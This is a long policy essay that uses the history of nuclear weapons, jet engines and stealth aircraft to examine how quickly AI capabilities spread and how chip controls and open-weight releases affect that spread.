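A bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the form that sustains a chain reaction, so a state has to enrich it, now usually in large numbers of fast-spinning centrifuges. Reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then has to separate from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive and hard to hide completely. Even a secret centrifuge plant gives off heat, which, according to Montgomery, probably helped analysts find North Korea's site at Kangson.

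*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists what a state needs to build nuclear weapons: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A state that lacks several of these will take a long time or fail.

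However, a shortage of fissile material can't explain why the two dozen states that could build a bomb haven't. From 1953 the United States helped other countries build civilian reactors through its Atoms for Peace programme, and by 1960 many countries were planning or building plants that could produce fissile material. The material was becoming easier to obtain shortly before new nuclear states became rarer.

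Designing the weapon might be another barrier. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the history of the weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the paper argues, the bomb would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted one later would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

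Their evidence includes the wartime American project. They recall in The Independent that its physicists at first expected producing the material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

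An American experiment in the 1960s seems to suggest the opposite. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few young physicists with no weapons experience could design a bomb from public sources. Three physicists, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, took part, and by most accounts their design was credible. The laboratory classified its reports of December 1966 and March 1967, although the physicists had started from public material.

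The two findings are compatible. The Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody had known for certain in 1943, and they had two decades of open literature to read. They also produced only a design. They did not have to make plutonium, machine it or organise a factory, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe belongs to that later work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy about bomb physics could not hold proliferation back for long, but weak evidence about how quickly three physicists could have built a bomb.

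Model weights don't fit neatly into the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, for example in computer files. Nobody can put into words what a model's billions of weights contain, but a computer can copy them perfectly.

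### Why the Khan network's help could slow a programme

If know-how were the bottleneck, help from an experienced state should speed up a weapons program. Such help was fairly common. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, covering enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. He then examines A. Q. Khan's network, which he considers one of the cases where such help was most likely to have worked.

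Khan took incomplete and partly inaccurate centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium that had already abandoned the design. The centrifuge joined several rotors with flexible bellows and spun them through speeds at which a rotor can shake itself apart. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge with a single rotor that stayed below those speeds. Switching to Khan's design forced it to change the rest of its enrichment plans, which caused delays.

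Iran and Libya acquired the same difficult centrifuge. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge for it. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009.

The help also exposed the programmes, because every customer needed the same parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they had penetrated his network so thoroughly that they could track one shipment from the factory until it was intercepted on a German-owned ship in 2003. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, most famously with the Stuxnet virus. North Korea got more from the network. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used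 plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges was, on balance, good for nonproliferation. That seems plausible for Iran and Libya. For Pakistan, he relies on the estimate from the first section that its design took three times as long as simpler home-grown ones. That comparison is weaker than it looks because states that develop their own centrifuges probably have more engineers and industry than states that go looking for plans. Montgomery himself observes that those who seek help are often the least able to use it. Pakistan might have been slow with any design, and it did get the bomb.

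The closest thing in AI to Khan's blueprints is a training recipe that a developer steals or reads in a paper but can't follow with its own chips and staff. Stolen weights are much easier to use because the thief has far less to build. Intelligence agencies could infer intent from the trade in Khan's parts, but they can infer almost nothing from a download of an open model, because hundreds of thousands of people download weights for ordinary reasons.

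### States that chose not to build

The main reason is that most states decided against the bomb. According to Montgomery, Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina pursued them to a limited extent, but all of them stopped because they lacked a clear reason to continue. He warns that lack of motivation is difficult to study. Still, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being much poorer than most of these countries. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a Pakistani prime minister, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to in order to get the bomb.

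According to Asterisk, other governments influenced these decisions in several ways that reinforced one another:

- The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons and its nuclear members not to share the technology.
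- From 1974 suppliers agreed on a list of items that they would export only under international inspection.
- The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.
- A norm against acquiring the weapons grew until 191 states had signed the treaty.

The timing gives this account some support. At first the treaty was weak, and France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not join. India's 1974 test alarmed other countries into tightening the rules, treaty membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and few new nuclear states have appeared since. But the timing would also fit if the states that most wanted the bomb, and could afford it, had already built it.

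Security guarantees also don't explain every case. Britain and France built weapons despite their alliance with the United States, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped their programmes despite being neutral. Sanctions did not stop North Korea. They may have deterred other states, but a state that never starts a programme leaves little evidence of why. Most likely, materials and skill determined how fast a programme moved, while politics and motive determined how many states started and finished one.

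### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It gives three reasons. Few companies can make the chips, just as few states can enrich uranium. The amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the power of a bomb. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count and track them, unlike algorithms or data.

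Their proposals follow nuclear practice closely. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check chips' locations against the records, partly with tamper-evident cameras, and verify that old chips had been destroyed. A chip can also estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and it could shut down if someone moved it to an unauthorised country.

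The evidence cited for the second step is a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. The chart covers models trained with roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Compute would look decisive over so wide a range, especially because training methods were improving at the same time. The correlation is much weaker evidence about two rivals whose compute budgets differ by a factor of ten, as the short lag of DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

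A more serious difficulty is that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly. McNamara's study warned that the cost of a bomb could fall by a factor of two to five. The compute needed to match an existing AI model probably falls by a factor of ten or more every year. The minimum amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, so a limit that inspectors set decades ago can still make sense, but a limit on chips soon goes out of date.

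Inspectors would also find the use of chips harder to judge than the use of fissile material. Asterisk suggests that compute is the most likely choke point for AI, because training takes large clusters of machines that outsiders can locate, but adds that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the machines were doing good or harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency knows which activities in a civilian reactor could lead to a weapon, but there is no agreed equivalent for activities in an AI cluster. Customers can also use chips in another country over the internet, which has already caused problems for American export controls.

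### A design, a device and a file

The comparison works best when each part of a bomb programme is set beside the part of AI that does the same job.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published physics or a bomb design | A paper on training methods | The scarce input, and the skill to use it |
| Enriched uranium or plutonium | Compute for a training run | A design or method, and skill |
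| A finished warhead | Trained weights | A way to deliver the warhead, or chips to run the model |
| American bombs stationed in Europe | A closed model that customers use through a service | The owner's continued permission |

The Livermore physicists reached the first row of the table. Their design was useless without fissile material, just as a paper on training is useless without compute. Someone who downloads weights starts at the third row, past the stage where uranium delayed the Soviet Union and centrifuges delayed Iran. They still need chips to run the model, but they can rent them. Makrehchi (2025) briefly makes the same objection in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, he argues, while models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights.

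AI capability can also spread more easily than nuclear weapons because a trained model can be copied. The United States had spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb by October 1945, roughly $34 billion in today's money. The Soviet Union had stolen American plans but still had to pay for its own plants. By contrast, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, everyone who downloaded it got the result of the whole training run.

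Finished warheads have reached new states in large numbers only once, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine then had nuclear weapons on their soil without building any, although Moscow kept control of the launch systems. This is the closest nuclear parallel to a release of model weights. It happened at once, whereas Pakistan and North Korea needed decades to build their weapons. Governments could reverse it by sending the warheads back to Russia, but nobody could recall every copy of K3's weights.

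Suppose nine developers have a dangerous capability, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of publishing the weights or letting them leak. The chance that at least one does so is 37 per cent within a year (1 − 0.95⁹) and 90 per cent within five years (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). These numbers are only illustrative, and real developers' decisions affect one another. If nine nuclear states each had a 5 per cent chance per year of helping another state get the bomb, they would add about one new nuclear state every two years. A single release of weights makes the capability available to everyone, so the restraint of the other eight developers no longer helps. In practice, some developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, publish their weights as a matter of policy.

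### Training under controlled inputs

Vermeer says nuclear-style governance might suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model meets the last two conditions fairly well, since it takes huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Using a model with public weights meets neither. Nuclear history is therefore a better guide to who will train frontier models than to who will use them.

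Even for training, the nuclear record probably makes controls look more effective than they would be in AI. Most states that could build the bomb did not want it enough to do so, and they gave up little by going without. AI companies want better models for ordinary commercial reasons, and models that are better at writing software tend to be better at attacking it. Z.ai could train GLM-5.3 without wanting a cyberweapon. Chip controls would therefore have to hold back developers with strong reasons to get around them, and the states that had such reasons to get around nuclear controls mostly succeeded.

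According to Asterisk, it also took three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to build a strong system of nuclear rules. At the current pace, AI developers would release several generations of models in three years.

The part of the nuclear treaty most relevant to the small group is the nuclear states' promise not to pass the technology on. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that chip controls can't prevent this kind of transfer, because once developers publish the weights of a model that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, those weights are "irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international ban on releasing models as good as an expert virologist. The ban would have to cover every developer able to train such a model and be in force before the first release.

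## Why can so few countries build advanced jet engines?

Jet engines are a better test than nuclear weapons of how long a lack of know-how alone can hold a country back, because politics kept many states from building nuclear weapons. No treaty forbids jet engines, and China and India have both spent decades trying to build good ones. Yet nearly all advanced fighter engines still come from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and, more recently, China. The first jet engines, by contrast, spread within a few years.

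### How the Soviet Union copied the Nene

A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back. Germany flew the first jet aircraft in 1939, Britain followed in 1941, the United States in 1942 and the Soviet Union in 1946. Companies in several countries soon built Rolls-Royce's Nene engine, which first ran in 1944. Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, lists Australia and Canada among them, and The Spectator (1953) names Hispano-Suiza as the French licence-holder.

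The Soviet Union built the British Nene jet engine without a licence. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow ordered Nenes and smaller Derwent engines in the spring of 1946, and Britain agreed because it was short of money and wanted Soviet timber. The engines arrived in 1947. The supply minister told Parliament that there were 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1951), but a junior minister quoted in Flight International two years later said there were 35 Nenes. Placha Hetman (2020), in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, an enthusiast's history, dates the secret Soviet decision to copy both engines to February 1947, a month before the first ten left England.

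The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947, powered by a Nene engine that Britain had supplied. By October 1949, a little over two and a half years after the first engine delivery, Soviet squadrons had the aircraft and factories were making an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity.

British forecasts had been too optimistic. Foreign secretary Ernest Bevin, who opposed the sale, warned that copies might appear in three to five years. Rolls-Royce was confident that it would stay several steps ahead of any customer. An MP recalled in Hansard that experts at the supply ministry had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines. In 1953 the government put Britain's 1946 lead at about five years, and the supply minister said in Hansard that the sale had cut it by about two years. The Soviet Union might well have caught up anyway. In May 1954 it displayed bombers with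 a newer type of engine that nobody had sold it and that looked more powerful than Britain's best.

The copies were not very good at first. Turbine blades slowly stretch as they spin fast in hot gas, which engineers call creep. Rolls-Royce used a nickel alloy called Nimonic 80, which resisted creep better than the Soviet substitute did. According to Placha Hetman, inspectors rejected more than 30 per cent of the blade castings for the Derwent copy, and the engine rarely lasted the 100 hours it was supposed to run between overhauls. But the original was rated for only 125 hours, so a mediocre copy was still useful. The factories also learned quickly. One engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and about 4,700 by March 1949.

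### Blades hotter than their melting point

In the Derwent, the gas reached the turbine at 849 °C, far below the melting point of the blades. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust, so designers kept raising the temperature. In a modern fighter engine the gas is above 1,600 °C, but the nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,350 °C.

The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out through tiny holes, forming a protective film over the surface. A ceramic coating adds insulation. Each blade is also a single crystal, because ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them at high temperatures.

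Making such a blade takes many steps, of which these are the main ones:

1. Workers form a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and mould wax around it in the shape of the blade.
2. They cover the wax with more ceramic and melt it out, which leaves a hollow mould with the core inside.
3. They pour in molten alloy under vacuum and lower the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom lets only one crystal grow into the blade.
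4. They dissolve the core, drill the holes and apply the coating.

If the core shifts slightly or the mould cools unevenly, the blade is scrap. Small error rates also add up. In a 20-step process, 82 per cent of the blades are good if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent are if each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Staff raise these rates by making thousands of blades, finding out why some failed and adjusting their furnaces. A manual can list the settings, but they may not suit a different furnace or batch of alloy.

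The finished engine also has to be extremely reliable. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that a 0.1 per cent probability of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that were the risk on each flight, a pilot who flew 200 times a year would have an 18 per cent chance of engine failure that year.

### What China learned from a licence

China tried to buy this skill in 1975, when the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed a deal to produce the Spey, a Rolls-Royce engine from the 1960s. Xian got advanced machine tools, test equipment, and training in Britain for 400 engineers and workers, according to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019). It agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits. Its managers thought their engineers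 could take a few samples apart and copy them.

Rolls-Royce's advisers told Chinese engineers that people learn to build an engine by building many. Xian did not let the advisers into its factory, so the engineers visited them at their hotels to ask questions. China certified its own version, the WS-9, in 2003, and serial production began several years later. *Powering Proliferation*, a CSIS think-tank report by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, dates the first domestically made engines even later, to 2013, and says people had expected the whole process to take about ten years.

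The later Chinese programmes relied less on a single licence. For the WS-10, Chinese engineers drew on the Russian engine of the Su-27, a fighter China was assembling under licence. The WS-15, meant for the J-20 stealth fighter, is China's most advanced engine.

India had built Russian fighter engines under licence for decades, but it also struggled to design its own. It began developing the Kaveri engine in 1989 for a light fighter, the Tejas. The engine was too heavy and produced too little thrust, and in 2008 India separated its development from the Tejas programme. The Tejas flies with American engines, and engineers have since worked on a version of the Kaveri for unmanned aircraft.

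| Engine | Country | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene copy | Soviet Union | 1947 | In squadrons by October 1949 | Under 3 |
| WS-9 (Spey) | China | 1975 | Certified in 2003 | 28 |
| WS-10 | China | 1980s | In fighters from about 2010 | Roughly 25 |
| WS-15 | China | Late 1990s | Series-built J-20 flew with it in December 2025 | About 27 |
| Kaveri | India | 1989 | Not in any aircraft in service | 37 so far |

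The date for the WS-15 is less certain than the others because it comes from Military Watch Magazine, as reported by the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. According to the same report, the last big obstacle was maintaining the quality of the single-crystal blades and turbine discs in mass production. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* puts the engine's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons. The American F119 produces 156 and entered service in the F-22 in 2005, so China is about twenty years behind on thrust.

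Building an engine with enough thrust is easier than making it last. Holderness and colleagues, whose evidence runs to about 2022, say Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, so an air force using them needs at least four times as many to fly the same hours. No comparable figure for the WS-15 engine is public. The upgraded J-20A flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 (Newdick, 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026), published the same day in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, still treats the switch to the WS-15, and how soon combat units will get the aircraft, as the main open question.

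### Complexity or neglect?

Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They contrast Imperial Germany, which could build a battleship to rival Britain's Dreadnought, with China, which struggled to build fighters as good as America's. Jet engines seem to fit this argument well, since the delay grew from under three years to nearly thirty.

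But the Nene and the Spey differ in more than complexity. The Soviet Union already had experienced engine designers, gave the project high priority and built hundreds of engines. Xian signed its contract during the Cultural Revolution and built ten. Cheung and colleagues also blame a lack of money and political support. Over twenty years, China spent about 5 per cent of what a Western programme would have cost on one of its main fighter engines. In 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aero-engine experts, most of them retired.

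The WS-15 is better evidence for the Gillis' argument, because China started it with far more money and still needed more than 25 years. India's experience also supports their argument. But it is too strong to claim that imitation saves nothing, because China got useful tools and designs from Britain and Russia. It now has a modern engine in production, sooner than the Gillis' summary would lead one to expect.

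Jet engines changed so much that the time it took to copy an early one was a poor guide to later ones. Using the Nene to predict how long the Spey would take to copy would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about ten. GPT-2's six-month replication lag could be a similarly poor guide if training frontier models becomes much more complicated.

### Does training a model take this kind of skill?

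So far there is little sign of such a change in AI. If training depended on skills as hard to pass on as those of blade casting, the replication lags of four to 23 months would be very surprising, although they come from only five cases.

One likely reason is that AI developers find out quickly whether something works. They can try an idea on a small model and test it the same day, whereas it may take hundreds of hours of running to find out that a blade stretches too much. Working code also behaves much the same on another company's chips of the same type, so a new employee who knows how to do something can often show colleagues within weeks, while a foundry has to adjust its process again for its own equipment. This argument is based on how the work is done, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

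Open-weight models are a close parallel to the Spey. Xian's engineers could take the engine apart and still not know how to make one, and people who download Kimi K3 can inspect every weight without learning how Moonshot trained it. In both cases, most of the process can't be learned from the product. Designs also leave out much of it, as the thieves of stealth secrets found. But K3 differs from an engine in that developers can use it to train other models through distillation.

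### Chips are the closer match

Advanced chips resemble jet engines much more than AI models do. Making a chip takes roughly a thousand steps, and each step has to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time for nine chips in ten to work. Engineers reach such rates through long experience on the production line. A rival that owns an Nvidia chip can learn very little from it about how the Taiwanese company TSMC made it.

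Jet engine makers and chipmakers also both depend on machines that few companies can build. Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese engine makers still had to import the most complex machine tools from countries including Germany, Japan and Italy. Chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Chinese chipmakers have bought foreign equipment for years and still trail TSMC.

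If chips follow the pattern of jet engines, China could take a decade or two to make its own equivalents of the best foreign chips. It will probably need less than the thirty years it took with the Spey engine, because the Chinese government treats chips as a top priority, which it never did with the Spey. A delay of a decade or two would give export controls on chips more time to work.

### Who depends on the maker

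Each engine powers only one aircraft and wears out, so a country that buys engines has to keep buying them, along with spare parts and often repairs. Holderness and colleagues report that China bought four of Russia's AL-31F engines in 2001 and was buying 45 a year by 2011.

This dependence gives the maker some control after the sale. In the early 1950s Britain wanted to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, and the United States feared that the Soviet Union would copy the plane's Avon engines. According to Smithsonian magazine, a British Cabinet committee proposed that British technicians do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the engines' first 18 months of service. Under the proposal, airlines could keep spare engines abroad only in buildings that Britain owned and supervised. Officials even considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the key to the British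 embassy. The Americans thought these rules too weak, but such rules were possible because an engine needs maintenance and can be stored under supervision.

If Russia had stopped selling engines in 2011, China would have had to ground some of its fighters as their engines wore out. Moonshot has no such hold over people who download K3, because weights need no maintenance and anyone who has them can copy them freely. If Moonshot closed down, those people could keep using K3 as long as they had chips to run it, though they would have to look elsewhere for a better model.

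## Why did stealth aircraft take decades to spread?

Stealth aircraft are hard for radar to detect. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published, in an open scientific journal, a theory of how an object's edges scatter radar waves. The United States put the first stealth aircraft into service 21 years later, and Russia did not have one until 2020.

### From Ufimtsev's paper to the Su-57

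| Event | Year | Years after Ufimtsev's paper | Years after the F-117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ufimtsev's paper (Soviet Union) | 1962 | 0 | – |
| F-117 attack aircraft (United States) | 1983 | 21 | 0 |
| B-2 bomber (United States) | 1997 | 35 | 14 |
| F-22 fighter (United States) | 2005 | 43 | 22 |
| F-35 fighter (United States) | 2015 | 53 | 32 |
| J-20 fighter (China) | 2017 | 55 | 34 |
| Su-57 fighter (Russia) | 2020 | 58 | 37 |

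The years are when each aircraft entered service, and some are disputed. The Diplomat gives 1987 for the F-117, but the first squadron was ready in 1983 and the US Air Force kept the aircraft secret until 1988.

China's 34-year lag behind the F-117 includes a long period when it was not trying to build a stealth aircraft. It started the J-20 programme in the late 1990s, about 15 years after the F-117 entered service, and then took nearly 20 years, roughly as long as the Americans had spent on the F-22. Measured from the F-22, the lag is 12 years for China and 15 for Russia, but that treats the J-20 and Su-57 as the F-22's equals, which many analysts doubt.

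In 2026, only the United States, China and Russia have stealth fighters in production. China makes a second type, the J-35. Turkey has flown a prototype, and Britain, Italy and Japan are designing a fighter together for the mid-2030s. South Korea's new KF-21 reflects less radar than older fighters, but it carries its missiles externally, which increases its radar reflection. Stealth bombers have spread even less. According to Asia Times' *The Myth of Russia and China's Peer Stealth Threat* (2025), the B-2 had gone 27 years without a foreign rival, and China had not yet deployed the H-20 bomber meant to match it.

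Many more countries fly stealth aircraft than build them, because the United States sells the F-35 to its allies. More than ten other countries have it. They rely on American spare parts and software updates, so they are more like customers of a closed AI model than like people who have downloaded a model's weights.

### What stealth requires

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. Engineers express the size of an aircraft's echo as its radar cross-section, an area usually written σ. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance. For a given radar, this means

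detection range = k × σ^(1/4)

where k depends on the radar. To cut the range to a tenth, designers have to cut the cross-section to a ten-thousandth. If a radar can detect an ordinary fighter with a cross-section of 5 m² at 400 km, it can detect one of 0.0005 m² at 40 km.

Most of the reduction in a stealth aircraft's radar echo comes from its shape. Designers angle the surfaces to reflect waves away from the radar, line up the edges, hide the front of the engines and put the weapons inside. Coatings that turn some of the radar energy into heat reduce the echo further.

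The same arithmetic explains why builders need such tight tolerances. Suppose a badly fitted panel adds 0.0075 m² to the cross-section. On the ordinary fighter, that increases the detection range by about 150 metres. On the stealth fighter, it makes the cross-section 16 times larger and doubles the detection range from 40 km to 80 km. Gilli and Gilli report that three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch (3 mm) can spoil an aircraft's stealth. Maintenance crews must meet this standard for as long as the aircraft flies, resealing panels after they open them and repairing worn coatings.

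A stealth fighter also has to find its enemies without revealing itself. An enemy receiver can pick up the fighter's radar signals from much farther away than the radar can detect a target. The fighter therefore needs a radar whose signals are hard to notice, sensors that only receive, and software that combines their data into one picture for the pilot.

### Why the theory was not enough

Ufimtsev's theory helps a designer calculate the radar echo from a given shape, but that is only the start of making a stealth aircraft. In the 1970s, engineers at the American firm Lockheed used a translation of his work in a computer program that predicted the echo of an aircraft made of flat panels. Computers of the time could not handle curved surfaces well, which is why the F-117 has such an angular shape.

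The F-117's stealthy shape was terrible for flying. Lockheed's engineers called an early version the Hopeless Diamond, and Kelly Johnson, the company's most famous designer, believed the aircraft would never fly. It flew because a computer constantly adjusted its controls. According to Gilli and Gilli, the software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people, and without it the aircraft could not taxi straight. Lockheed had already seen stealth interfere with flight when it lost a U-2 spy plane and its pilot after adding radar-absorbing material that spoiled the plane's aerodynamics.

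Nobody could have built an F-117 in 1962, even with Ufimtsev's paper. Much of the 21-year wait was for computers and flight controls good enough to apply his theory. The Soviet authorities let him publish it, which suggests that they saw little military use for it.

AI developers waited much less. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-3 three years later. The other things GPT-3 needed, chips and a huge amount of internet text, were already available. Published science can precede a capability by decades, but this mostly happens when builders still lack other things they need.

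### Gilli and Gilli's argument

In their argument about complexity, published in *International Security*, Gilli and Gilli consider both spying and taking products apart. They reason that an imitator gains on the original maker only if its industry can use what it learns without years of preparation and the maker's know-how spreads quickly.

The Gillis argue that neither condition holds any longer. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a small part of the know-how. The Gillis cite former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that such tacit knowledge is hard to steal because it can't be written down.

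The Gillis chose China as a test because copying should have been easy for it. Its economy grew more than thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, and its military budget grew about tenfold. It bought Russian fighters and hired engineers who had worked for Western companies. Yet the Gillis judged the J-20 of 2017 inferior to the F-22 in more than its engines. Its sides and rear reflected too much radar, and small extra wings near the nose enlarged the echo from the front. Chinese media reported problems with its flight software. Most of this evidence comes from photographs, press reports and anonymous sources, because China does not publish the J-20's radar cross-section.

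The Gillis also argue that copying saved China little money. They cite a rough estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against about $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. Their point about time is also weaker than it looks. The J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22, but China had mostly built fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country starting that far behind would normally take longer, so foreign help may have saved it years.

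The Gillis' last example is the F-22, which the United States stopped making in 2011. A 2017 study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. The Gillis treat this as the cost of copying one's own technology after only six years. Some of the money would go to tools and suppliers rather than relearning skills, but a foreign imitator would have to pay for tools and suppliers too.

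### Stolen data and a wreck in Serbia

According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. In CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* (2011), James Lewis gave a much lower figure of three to four terabytes of unclassified material lost to foreign intruders over a decade. He also described an alleged theft of stealth files from a military research site at China Lake, California. The National Interest's *How Chinese Military Modernization Took the U.S. Military By Surprise* (2021) cites a finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that Chinese hackers had taken technical details of the F-35.

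Two American court cases confirm that China sought and received this kind of help. In 2010 a jury convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2, of helping China design a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft.

Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in March 1999. China denies getting any of the wreckage. Lewis calls the denial "specious" because the Serbs kept large pieces and China was helping them during the war, but that evidence is circumstantial. Gilli and Gilli state as fact that China obtained the aircraft. Chinese engineers could have learned about the F-117's coatings and how its panels fitted together, but much less about designing a smoothly curved fighter like the J-20, which entered service 18 years after the shootdown.

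Lewis concluded that nobody had enough data to say whether the J-20 used American technology. Public evidence shows that spies took a lot of information, but not how much time the theft saved.

### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little when a technology has to beat an opponent's sensors. Radars keep improving, so aircraft have to become stealthier each year to stay as hard to detect.

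*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law also slow imitation, and that the Gillis said little about the arms trade. If these laws do slow imitation, complexity explains less of China's delay than the Gillis claim. Most countries that have stealth aircraft bought F-35s, which supports the article's point about trade.

In 2011, Lewis had raised a different objection, to Western companies' frequent claim that theft doesn't matter much because they will have something newer by the time the thief has a product. He pointed out that this fails for technologies that change slowly, and that the United States was still using military equipment from the 1980s and 1990s. A stolen AI model loses its commercial value much faster than a stolen fighter design, but if it can help someone attack a power grid, it will still be able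 to do so after better models come out.

Events since 2019 have also strengthened the critics' case. China now builds J-20s in large numbers and has flown a production J-20 with a modern Chinese engine. By most outside estimates, it has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. But the Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and that still looks right.

### Few buyers and many

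Complexity helps explain why China took so long once it started, but not why so few countries started at all. Cheung (2011) wrote that Britain, France and Sweden potentially had the technology for stealth aircraft but chose not to build them because of the huge cost, uncertain sales and their investment in ordinary fighters. Congress further shrank the market by barring exports of the F-22.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that a technology spreads slowly if it is expensive and complex and has only military uses, as stealth does. Technologies with commercial uses spread faster. Railways could move armies quickly, but countries built dense networks of them largely because businesses wanted to ship goods. AI has uses in shopping, farming and finance, so Horowitz expected military applications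 based on commercial AI to spread quickly as well.

Horowitz also considered the possibility that training advanced models would cost more than companies in most countries could afford. In that case, he thought, the technology would spread only deliberately, through trade, agreements between governments, or hacking. Training a leading model did become very expensive, but capabilities still spread within months, partly because some developers publish their models' weights. Horowitz had noted that companies were sharing their AI software openly and that a trained algorithm spreads more easily than hardware, but he did not say how far this would offset the cost of training.

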